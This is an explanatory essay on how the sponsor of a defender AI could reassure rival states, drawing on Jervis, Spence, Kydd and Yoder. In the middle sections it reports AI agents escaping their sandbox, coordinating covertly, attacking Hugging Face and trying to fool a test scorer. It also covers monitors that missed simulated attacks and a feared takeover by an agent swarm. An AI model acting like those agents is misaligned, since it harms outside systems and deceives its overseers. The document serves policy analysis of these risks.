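# How the sponsor of a defender AI could reassure its rivals: costly signals, self-binding and restraint

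## What is a defender AI, and why might a rival fear it?

A defender AI is a powerful AI system that a state or company deploys to detect, contain or disable rogue AI, which is AI that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. That state or company is the defender's sponsor, and a rival is any other state or company that must judge whether the defender threatens it. The United States and China are the obvious example of a sponsor and a rival, but a sponsor could also be an AI developer, with foreign governments among its rivals.

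A sponsor may be benign and want only protection, or it may be greedy and plan to use the defender to exploit the rival, and the rival cannot tell which. Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem with armies and missiles. A peaceful state wants to convince others that it is peaceful, but an aggressive state would say the same things. These scholars call the attempt to convince others "reassurance". Much of their work concerns costly signals, which are actions that carry information because a greedy state would lose more by taking them than a benign one would.

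### AI tools for hunting rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives a concrete picture of what a defender AI might be. He asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He looked at three options: nuclear explosions in space whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools.

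The AI tools come in two forms. "Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would hinder it without removing it, much as an invasive pest crowds out another species. "Hunter/killer AI" would also spread this way, but it would look for copies of the rogue AI and erase them.

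Both tools need advanced offensive cyber capabilities: they must be able to break into a computer, stay there and run their own processes. A hunter/killer AI must also be able to beat an adaptable opponent, and it must remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer doubts that a designer can achieve both, because guardrails that keep the hunter under control might leave it too constrained to defeat an adversary that has none. He thinks a sponsor might make up for this by giving its hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI has to find computing power on machines it has broken into. He would like the vermin to have a kill switch, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover and use it. He calls all of these tools highly speculative, though more likely to work than the other two options.

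A rival could fear a tool that meets those requirements because it enters computers in any country without their owners' permission, spreads by itself, and may have no off switch. Vermeer does not discuss how a foreign government would see this tool, but he does discuss how one would see the electromagnetic pulse. In his rough example, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 nuclear detonations. Without communication and credible signals of intent, other nuclear powers would mistake them for a preemptive strike and respond with their own. A hunter/killer AI raises the same problem, though with less at stake in the first minutes. A government that finds foreign software spreading through its power grid or military networks has no quick way to know that those systems are not the target.

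### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2025 most of this was planning for a hypothetical. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) described a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor and noted that traditional defence planning deals with states and other human groups. RAND ran simulated crises in which officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

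In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without any person telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that it had meant to keep off the internet got onto it, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. The attack was well under way on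 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

The damage was small, but people in the industry were alarmed by how the same behaviour would look in a stronger system. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argues for slowing AI development, considers a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote in September 2026, so that period begins in March 2027. He presents the takeover as a worry, not a measured forecast, but he sees unreleased models.

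Companies have responded by working on emergency shutdown. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs.

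All of these measures act on computers and accounts that the company or its customer already controls. That was enough in July, when the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs on OpenAI's systems had ended, but it would not be enough against a rogue AI that had copied itself to machines elsewhere. As Axios notes, strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. Someone would have to reach those other machines, and some of them would be in a rival's territory. An automatic shutdown system becomes a matter for foreign governments once its sponsor extends it to other people's computers.

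### The security dilemma

A rival can have reason to fear a defender AI even if its sponsor is entirely benign. The classic explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety, and the measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. The others then arm in reply, and the first state may end up worse off than before. This is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that its severity depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The other is whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Together they give four possible worlds:

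| | Offence and defence look alike | Offence and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world. States that want only safety acquire the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | A peaceful state can show its aims by its choice of arms, but aggression still pays. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma remains, but states can make themselves safe without threatening others very much. | The safest world. Peaceful states can protect themselves and everyone can see that they are doing so. |

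Jervis was thinking of armies and weapons, but his test of whether offence and defence look different can also be applied to a defender AI, which does badly on it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) compares the offensive and defensive uses of AI in cyber security and finds that they overlap significantly. An AI system that automatically probes a network for weak points can help the owner to repair them or an attacker to exploit them. The overlap is even greater for a hunter/killer AI, because it defends by breaking into computers. If it can disable a rogue AI on a foreign server, it can very probably disable the server's ordinary software too, and the two uses differ only in their target. Detection raises a similar problem, because a defender must watch a great deal of traffic to find a rogue AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that systems that analyse vast data streams for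 governments could also enable surveillance and social control.

Inspection might help in principle, but it is hard for AI, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear technology is specialized and has infrastructure that outsiders can observe. But military and civilian AI are deeply mixed and often do identical things, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

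Whether attack or defence has the advantage is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that work on AI defences may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways. A rival therefore cannot count on defence having the advantage (the lower row of the table), and a cautious one will plan for the upper left corner.

Jervis also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings large gains, mutual hostility does serious harm, being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Rogue AI helps meet the first two conditions because it threatens both sides. A powerful defender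 AI makes the third much harder to meet.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much worse. Suppose that a rival gains *b* by tolerating the defender of a benign sponsor, loses *L* by tolerating that of a greedy one, and pays *c* if it resists the defender, whatever the sponsor's aims. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gives to the sponsor being benign. Tolerating the defender is the better choice when

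*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*, which is the same as *p* > (*L* − *c*)/(*L* + *b*).

With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *L* = 10, the rival has to be about 73% sure that the sponsor is benign. If the defender is powerful enough to raise *L* to 100, this rises to about 97%. A stronger defender therefore requires more convincing reassurance. If a sponsor improves its defender but not its signals, a rival may stop tolerating the defender even though the sponsor's intentions have not changed.

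### Three fears

The calculation assumes the rival fears only that the sponsor is greedy. The rival may have two other fears, and signals of good intent ease some of the three better than others.

If the rival suspects that the present sponsor is greedy, it needs evidence about the sponsor's intentions. A signal that a greedy sponsor would not send can settle the question, or at least move *p* in the right direction.

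A rival may also fear the sponsor's future leaders, even if it trusts the present ones. Governments lose elections and companies change owners and chief executives, but a defender AI built by a benign sponsor will still exist afterwards, probably in a stronger version. Proof of the present leaders' intentions therefore reassures the rival only to the extent that those leaders set up restrictions their successors could not easily remove.

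The remaining fear is that the defender AI will escape control, and the sponsor's good intentions do almost nothing to rule that out. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer AI could be both effective and controllable, and that doubt applies whether the sponsor is benign or greedy. Sponsors also cannot yet point to reliable supervision. Axios reports results that Anthropic published for the automated monitoring described in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report. In ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, and it caught only eight every time. Those results cover one company's system and one model, and a dedicated defender AI might have better supervision. But a sponsor could make large sacrifices to prove its good will and still be careless, so a rival with this fear needs to see test results, failure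 records and a shutdown mechanism that works.

These fears are hard to tell apart from the outside. In September 2026, during a state visit by China's president to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems with no political decision behind them. A greedy sponsor of a defender AI could pass off a deliberate intrusion as a malfunction, and a benign sponsor that reported a real malfunction might not be believed.

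### What a fearful rival can do

The rival's mildest response is to build its own defender. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, describes under-resourced organisations that face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot adopt AI defences themselves. It applies this to countries whose adversaries attack with the best models while price, infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps equivalent tools from their own defenders. A rival that had to rely on the sponsor's defender would be in a similar position, which gives it a motive to build one. But a second defender would bring new risks, because both systems would be able to break into foreign computers, they might meet on the same networks, and either could mistake the other for a rogue AI. Building it in haste would add to the danger. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps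 and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads AI developers to cut corners on safety.

A rival could instead try to stop the defender before it is ready. In the same volume, Karl Mueller discusses attacks on a country's AI development, from open military strikes to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination that the attacker could keep secret. Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes an opponent is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon thinks this belief would be mistaken. He argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Such a power could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its weapons by other means. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less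 to lose from a defender AI than it may think. But Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false belief can also start a war.

Mueller sorts the ways of averting such attacks into three groups: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish them, and making the status quo more attractive than attacking. The sponsor of a defender AI could use all three, but the first two suit its situation poorly. The first includes hiding and hardening the facilities, and a rival that already suspects the sponsor would take a hidden defender as confirmation. The second requires knowing who attacked, which covert sabotage can conceal. Reassurance, which belongs to the third group, addresses the fear that would prompt the attack.

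A benign sponsor also needs the rival's help. Vermeer concludes that one country acting alone is unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments would have to rely on rapid measures coordinated with partners, ideally planned before any crisis. A rival that trusts the defender might let it search the rival's networks, or might search them itself and share what it finds. A rival that doesn't trust the defender will try to shut it out, and the sponsor won't be able to reach any copies of the rogue AI on the rival's computers.

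## What makes a signal of peaceful intent believable?

A sponsor that wants its rival's help will probably begin by announcing that its defender AI attacks only rogue AI. A greedy sponsor would make the same announcement. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk usually leaves the rival as unsure as before about the sponsor's type, meaning its hidden intention, benign or greedy. The rival can learn more from costly signals.

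### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can carry this kind of information. He considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, but who can see how much education they have chosen to get.

In his example, some applicants do work worth 1 and the rest do work worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but the less productive applicants find it harder: *y* units of education cost them *y* in money and effort, and cost the others only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units and 1 to everyone else. Each applicant then does a small calculation:

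- A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − *r* after getting the education and with 1 otherwise, so education pays only if *r* is below 1.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *r*/2 or with 1, so education pays if *r* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which the two types act differently and the employer can tell them apart. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from it.

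A difference in cost is necessary but does not guarantee separation, because the same market can settle into a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone without the required education. If a wage of 2 requires more than 1 unit of education, even the productive applicants go without it, because it would cost them more than the extra 0.5 in wages. The employer then never meets an educated applicant and never learns what one would be worth. Spence also describes the reverse, in which everyone gets the education because the employer would assume that anyone without it was less productive.

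A rival could be unable to tell benign sponsors of a defender AI from greedy ones, either because neither kind sends a signal or because both send the same one. If the rival will trust only a sponsor that hands over the defender's complete source code, and no benign sponsor dares to do so because a rogue AI might get hold of it, the rival learns nothing from a refusal. Once most sponsors have published principles for their defenders, a sponsor without any looks suspicious, so greedy sponsors publish principles too.

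Spence, following Robert Jervis, separates signals, which the sender can change, from indices, which it cannot. Age is an index, and so is a criminal record, since nobody can undo a past crime. A sponsor's record is also an index. A government's past cyber operations against the rival, or OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026, help to set the rival's starting belief.

Spence's employer hires many people, sees how they turn out and corrects its beliefs. A rival, however, will meet very few defender AIs, and it may discover that it misjudged one only when the defender attacks. It therefore has to reason from greedy sponsors' incentives to estimate how many of them would send a particular signal, with almost no track record to check the estimate against.

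### The cost has to fall on the greedy sponsor

In Spence's example, education raises pay from 1 to 2 for both groups, but sponsors of defender AIs differ in what they gain from reassuring a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benign sponsor gains 3 if the rival tolerates its defender, because it avoids sabotage and gets help in the search for rogue AI. A greedy sponsor gains the same 3 and another 7 from exploiting the rival. If either had to give up 5 to win the rival's tolerance, only the greedy sponsor would do it, because it would gain 10 and the benign sponsor only 3. The rival should then take the sacrifice as evidence that the sponsor is greedy.

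To separate the two types, the gesture must cost the benign sponsor less than 3, and possibly nothing, and the greedy one more than 10. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), the political scientist Brandon Yoder argues more generally that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one, and that the greater its net cost to the dishonest sender, the more credible it is. Net cost matters because a greedy sponsor will weigh the signal's cost against what it expects to take from the rival later.

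Suppose a sponsor builds its defender so that it cannot touch the software that runs power stations, and the rival can confirm this. If rogue AI seldom hides in such software, a benign sponsor gives up very little, while a greedy one loses some of the targets it most wanted. This would be a better signal than a large donation to a foreign university, even if the donation cost the sponsor far more. A sponsor can also impose costs on itself by spending money now or over many years, agreeing to a penalty if it breaks a promise, or putting up money that it gets back if it keeps its word. In each case, the rival should ask how much a greedy sponsor would have lost by taking the same step.

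### How sure does the rival need to be?

Few signals completely separate benign sponsors from greedy ones. Some greedy sponsors will make the sacrifice needed to send the signal, and some benign ones will be too cautious or disorganised to send it. The rival therefore has to act on an estimate of how likely the sponsor is to be benign.

In the earlier calculation, tolerating a greedy sponsor's defender cost the rival 10 and resisting any defender cost it 2. Without the small gain from a benign sponsor's defender, those figures mean that wrongly tolerating a greedy sponsor costs the rival 8 and wrongly opposing a benign one costs it 2. The rival should therefore tolerate the defender only if the probability that the sponsor is benign is at least

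8/(8 + 2) = 0.8.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses. If the sponsor limits its defender so that a greedy sponsor could do only half as much harm with it, the loss from wrongly accepting a greedy sponsor falls from 8 to 4, and the threshold falls to 0.67. If instead a rogue AI is already spreading and the rival badly needs help, the loss from wrongly opposing a benign sponsor might rise to 8. The two losses would then be equal, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. A sponsor can therefore gain acceptance without changing the rival's opinion of it, by making the defender less dangerous or more useful.

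The sponsor needs a signal to change the rival's opinion. Suppose that 90% of benign sponsors and 20% of greedy ones would send a certain signal, and that the rival starts with a belief of 0.5 that the sponsor is benign. Out of 100 such sponsors, 50 are benign, of which 45 send the signal, and 50 are greedy, of which 10 send it. Since 45 of the 55 sponsors that send the signal are benign, the rival's belief rises to 45/55, or 0.82, which is just enough for it to stop opposing the defender. If the rival starts at 0.3, then 27 benign and 14 greedy sponsors send the signal, and its belief rises only to 27/41, or 0.66, so it still opposes the defender.

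| Belief before | Belief if the sponsor sends the signal | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

A benign sponsor is 4.5 times as likely as a greedy one to send the signal. This persuades only a rival that already puts the probability that the sponsor is benign at about 0.47 or higher. The right-hand column shows the risk to a benign sponsor of staying silent when the rival expects a signal. Silence lowers a rival's estimate from 0.7 to 0.23, even though one benign sponsor in ten would stay silent.

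If a rival initially sees a 0.3 probability that the sponsor is benign, the sponsor can reassure it more by making the signal harder to fake than by making it easier to send. If the signal is so easy to send that every benign sponsor sends it, the rival's belief after seeing it rises from 0.66 to 0.68. If the signal is instead hard enough to fake that only 10% of greedy sponsors send it, the belief rises to 0.79. At 9%, the belief reaches 0.81 and the rival tolerates the defender.

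### Kydd's model of reassurance

Spence's applicants know what education will cost them before they start, but a state making a gesture to another often doesn't know how much it will lose, because that depends on how the other side responds. A state that cuts its forces loses little if its rival does the same, and a great deal if the rival takes advantage. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance around this risk in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

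Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes lay out the model with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each knows its own type but not the other's. A player's payoff depends on both choices and on its type:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
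| **Benign player defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Greedy player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Greedy player defects** | 2 | 0 |

A greedy player (Yoder and Haynes write "hostile") does better by defecting whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A benign player would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in the stag hunt, a game named after hunters who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. A benign player defects only out of fear that the other will defect. A player of either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the other defects.

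Kydd defines trust as the probability, *t*, that a player gives to the other being benign. Suppose the players meet once and benign players cooperate. A benign player can expect 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it needs a trust of at least 0.5 to cooperate. This minimum rises with the loss from being exploited. If the loss were 5 instead of 1, the minimum would be about 0.83. Two benign players who trust each other less than the minimum will both defect, and each will take the other's defection as confirmation of its distrust.

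#### Adding a trial round

Kydd's solution is to let the players meet twice, in a trial round and then a main round. The payoffs in the trial round are those in the table multiplied by a number α, so an α of 0.5 halves the stakes. After the trial round, each player sees what the other did and revises its trust.

Take a trust of one third, which is too low for cooperation in a single meeting, and let α be 1. Suppose that benign players cooperate in the trial round and greedy ones defect, so that each player afterwards knows the other's type. Neither type has a reason to act differently:

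- A greedy player that defects in the trial round has a one-third chance of exploiting a benign partner for 2, and then gets nothing in the main round. Its expected total is 0.67. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect to lose 0.33 in the trial round, mostly because it is likely to have met another greedy player. It can then expect 0.67 from betraying a benign partner in the main round. Its total is 0.33, so pretending does not pay.
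- A benign player that cooperates can expect to break even in the trial round. In the main round it cooperates only with a partner that has proved itself, which is worth 0.67. If it defects in the trial round instead, it can expect 0.33, and afterwards nobody cooperates with it. Cooperating is worth the risk.

The result changes if the stakes of the trial are too low or too high. With α at 0.4, a greedy player would give up very little by cooperating in the trial round and would gain more than that by betraying its partner in the main round. Some greedy players therefore cooperate in the trial, so a benign player can no longer be sure that a partner who cooperated is also benign. With α at 3, the trial is so dangerous that benign players defect too.

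With these payoffs and trust below 0.5, α must lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) for the trial to separate the types. If trust is one third, the range is 0.67 to 2. The upper limit is above the lower one however small *t* is, which is why Kydd could write that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The range exists because greedy players give something up when they cooperate with a cooperative partner, accepting 1 when they could have had 2. Benign players give up nothing, so they will always run slightly greater risks than greedy ones.

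#### Does the range exist in practice?

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that real states can find a gesture that benign states would make and greedy ones would not. Yoder and Haynes explain this doubt as a "Goldilocks problem". When states are afraid, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for benign ones, and when exploitation is difficult, greedy states make the gesture too. Kydd replies that states can adjust the size of the first step to suit their level of trust.

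The reply is correct in theory, but the same formula shows that it would be hard to act on. At a trust of 0.3, the trial may be worth anything from 60% to 150% of the main round. At 0.1 it must be worth between 20% and 25%, and at 0.05 between 10% and about 11%, so the rivals who most need reassurance have the least room for error. No government can measure the stakes of a cyber security arrangement that precisely, and both governments would have to arrive at much the same figure. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory tests, benign players with low initial trust cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

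Players must also be able to take a first step that is smaller than the main round. If the smallest available step has the same stakes as the main round, so that α cannot be less than 1, benign players need a trust of at least 0.25 before they will take it. Spence found that signalling fails for a similar reason in his market if applicants can get only 1 or 3 units of education, because 1 unit is too little to tell them apart and 3 units are more than even the productive ones find worthwhile.

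In a trial round, the sponsor of a defender AI might let the rival's engineers study a weakened version of the defender, while the rival lets that version search one civilian network. Either side could cheat, the engineers by passing on ways to evade the defender and the sponsor by leaving spyware behind. If neither does, the rival opens more of its networks. Kydd's model implies that the trial network must hold something a greedy sponsor would want to take at once, because otherwise such a sponsor would behave well and wait for access to the other networks.

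Good behaviour in a trial is also weaker evidence when the players already trust each other. At a trust level of two thirds, benign players will cooperate in the main round even if they learned nothing from the trial. Greedy players know this, so they cooperate in the trial and betray their partners afterwards. The result is a pooling outcome, in which everyone looks trustworthy during the trial. To make greedy players reveal themselves at that level of trust, the trial would have to put at least a third more at stake than the main round, which defeats the purpose of a trial.

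### Combining several signals

A sponsor that has no single strong signal may have several weak ones. Suppose every benign sponsor would send each of four signals, and half of greedy sponsors would send any given one. Each signal is then twice as likely to come from a benign sponsor. If the rival starts with a belief of 0.3 that the sponsor is benign, the odds are 3 to 7. Each signal doubles those odds if the signals are independent, meaning that a greedy sponsor that fakes one is no more likely to fake the next. Three signals raise the odds to 24 to 7, a belief of 0.77. A fourth raises them to 48 to 7, a belief of 0.87, which is above the rival's threshold of 0.8.

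But a greedy sponsor that fakes one signal may well fake them all. In that case, half of greedy sponsors send all four signals and the rest send none, so the four together carry no more information than one. The odds double only once, to 6 to 7, which raises the rival's belief to just 0.46. In an intermediate case, a greedy sponsor that has faked one signal fakes each of the others with a probability of 80%. About a quarter of greedy sponsors then send all four, and the rival's belief reaches 0.63.

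For a defender AI, the pessimistic case is probably closer to the truth, because a greedy sponsor would fake every signal for the same purpose. Suppose a greedy sponsor expects to gain 10 if the rival tolerates its defender, and each signal costs it 2. It will send four signals, at a total cost of 8, as readily as one. Six signals would cost it 12, so it would send none. Signals that a greedy sponsor would fake together can therefore still help if their combined cost exceeds what it hopes to gain, provided a benign sponsor can bear that cost.

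Signals are closer to independent when a greedy sponsor would need different people to fake each one. Four policy documents from one ministry are close to a single signal, since officials who would mislead the rival in one would mislead it in the others. A law passed by the sponsor's parliament, access for foreign inspectors and open publication by the defender's engineers are harder to fake together, because a greedy government would need each group to cooperate or be unaware of the deception.

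A missing signal can also undo most of the effect of several others. Suppose now that 90% of benign sponsors and 45% of greedy ones would send each of the four independent signals, so benign sponsors are still twice as likely to send each one. Three signals raise the rival's belief that the sponsor is benign from 0.3 to 0.77, as before. If the sponsor then withholds the fourth, for example by refusing an inspection, that belief falls to 0.38, only a little above where it started, because a greedy sponsor is five and a half times as likely to withhold a signal.

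### When cheap talk can still inform

In Kydd's model, a plain promise does little to reassure because both types of player are better off if the other side cooperates, so both will say whatever encourages it. Even a benign player that has decided to defect out of fear would promise to cooperate, since it gets 1 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects. Yoder and Haynes note that Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reached conclusions favourable to offensive realism with a model in which states can only talk.

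Talk is more useful once trust is high enough. Two benign players with sufficient trust may still both defect if each expects the other to, because neither wants to be the only one to cooperate. Kydd ignores this possibility, reasoning that such players would hardly settle for the worse result, but they may need to talk to avoid it. A rival whose belief stands at 0.85 is willing to tolerate the defender but still needs to know when it will enter the rival's networks and how to recognise it. The sponsor can provide this information in an announcement, which works because the rival's doubts about the sponsor's type are no longer the obstacle.

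Talk can also be informative when the speaker will need to be believed again. Spence restricts his theory to people who enter the market too seldom to be expected to build a reputation for honest signalling. States deal with one another constantly, so a sponsor has a reason to report accurately now in order to be believed later. It could report each of its defender's intrusions within a day and let the rival check the reports against its own records. After a hundred accurate reports, the rival would have some reason to believe the next one. But a greedy sponsor might also send a hundred accurate reports to make the rival believe the one false report that mattered, so a reputation restrains the sponsor only while it is worth more than a single successful lie.

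Third parties may make a promise more believable by investing in the expectation that it will be kept. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, models two leaders who each fear that the other will break an agreement. If firms under strong competitive pressure make sufficiently costly changes in expectation of cooperation, "nice" leaders can reveal their preferences simply by saying that they intend to cooperate. For a defender AI, those firms might be cloud companies in both countries that rebuild their systems to work with it. If the sponsor then used the defender against the rival, companies in its own country would lose what they had invested. Breaking the promise would therefore be costly for the sponsor, and the rival could judge how costly by watching what the companies spend.

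## Why is reassuring a rival harder than threatening one?

Whether a state threatens a rival or reassures it, the rival cannot see the state's intentions and knows that it may be lying. Most scholars think states can overcome this problem when they threaten, but one prominent school thinks they cannot when they reassure. Yoder asks why methods that work for threats should fail for reassurance. He compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to win concessions in a dispute by convincing its opponent that it would fight. A state that bargains gains by making its aims look more hostile than they are, while a state that reassures gains by making them look friendlier. Yoder concludes that reassurance is possible but systematically harder. He writes about states, not AI, but each obstacle he describes has a counterpart for the sponsor of a defender AI.

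### When a sponsor has a reason to reassure

According to Yoder, a state will try to reassure a rival only under three conditions:

- The rival is unsure of the state's goals. Nothing will reassure a rival that already knows them to be hostile, and a rival that knows them to be friendly needs no reassurance.
- The state's real goals do not clash too badly with the rival's. The greediest states would rather take what they want at once, and accept the opposition that follows, than wait behind a show of friendliness.
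- The rival can make itself less vulnerable by doing something that hurts the state. If it cannot, its distrust costs the state nothing, and the state does better by exaggerating its demands.

All three conditions probably hold for the first sponsors of defender AIs. Their rivals would be unsure of their aims and could hurt them by sabotaging the defender, shutting it out or building one of their own. The rival can also learn a little from the condition about greed. A sponsor that tries to reassure a rival is probably not one of the greediest, because the greediest sponsors would use the defender against the rival as soon as they could.

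But the rival's power to hurt the sponsor may not last. Once no rival can sabotage the defender or keep it out, the sponsor loses its selfish reason to reassure anyone. That reason is strongest while the defender is in development, when the rival has the least to inspect.

A sponsor that prefers threats still needs to offer some reassurance. As Yoder explains, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, the threat "stop or I'll shoot" also contains a promise not to shoot someone who stops. A sponsor might warn that its defender will enter a rival's data centres unless the rival removes a rogue AI from them within a day. If the rival expects the defender to enter anyway, it gains nothing by complying.

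### A rising state has reason to hide its aims

A rival worries most about states that are gaining power, because it will become more vulnerable to them. It wants to learn their intentions early, while it is still strong enough to act, but a rising state's early behaviour reveals little. While the state is weak, stronger rivals can force it to cooperate whatever its aims. A greedy state has a further reason to cooperate, since trying to seize what it wants too early would provoke opposition that could end its rise. Benign and greedy states therefore behave alike until the greedy one is strong enough to pursue its aims openly.

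Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found China's intentions hard to judge in the early 2000s. China had made no significant attempt yet to revise the international order. But its cooperation with American-led institutions helped it avoid containment and keep its economy growing, so a hostile China would have cooperated too. The United States responded by hedging, a competitive policy short of war.

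Rising power has the opposite effect on threats, making them more believable. A state willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger, so its threats will still hold later. A bluffing state would rather back down and wait for better odds than risk a fight while it is weak, so bluffs become rarer.

A successful defender AI would make its sponsor a rising state, at least in cyber operations, because the sponsor has to keep improving it as rogue AI improves. An early version might get into poorly protected machines, but the rival's security teams could still catch it anywhere else. Keeping that version out of the rival's military networks would prove very little, because a greedy sponsor would do the same to avoid discovery.

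The rival can give a greedy sponsor less reason to hide its aims. Yoder suggests that a declining state could keep up some limited opposition however well the rising state behaves, which leaves a greedy state less to gain by pretending. For a defender AI, that might mean the rival never lets it near certain networks, even after years of good conduct. Yoder also suggests that the declining state could withdraw from a region, so that a greedy state can move in without waiting. Similarly, a rival might leave a valuable-looking network lightly guarded and watch whether the defender enters without cause. A greedy sponsor could still pass this test if it suspected a trap or was waiting for a larger prize.

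Such measures help only partly. The formal models that Yoder cites suggest that signals remain informative enough during a power shift to prevent full preventive war between benign states, but that when the shift is large, signals often fail to prevent damaging conflict short of war.

### The power-shift and type-shift problems

Some writers expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the AI governance researchers Patell and Guest (2026) consider this most extreme power shift. They call the use of such power to threaten another country's survival "trampling". They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI made this easy.

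One difficulty, called the power-shift problem, is that penalties that restrain a sponsor today may be too small to restrain it once AI has made it much stronger. A signal has to give the rival evidence of how the sponsor will behave after most of its present constraints have gone, and any penalty has to be large by the standards of that time. For example, if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. A forfeit equal to 5% of national income at the start would then be less than 0.4% of national income.

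Better information may not solve this problem. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a power shift can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. The weaker side may accept that the other means well today and still expect it to take advantage later. To reassure such a rival, the sponsor has to change either what it will be able to do later or what it would gain by taking advantage.

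The type-shift problem is that a benign sponsor may later change leaders or aims. Standard signalling models, including Kydd's, assume that a player's type stays the same throughout the game, but a government's type can change. Patell and Guest think rivals may expect any change to be for the worse, because dominance becomes more tempting as it comes within reach. No official has ever held power on this scale, so nobody's record shows how they would use it.

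Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much instability a rival can accept. Let *p* be the probability that a benign sponsor turns greedy before it gains the advantage. Let *V* be what the rival loses if the sponsor then exploits it, and *c* what the rival loses by attacking first. Even if the rival is certain that the sponsor is benign today, it will hold back only if

*pV* ≤ *c*, which is the same as *p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

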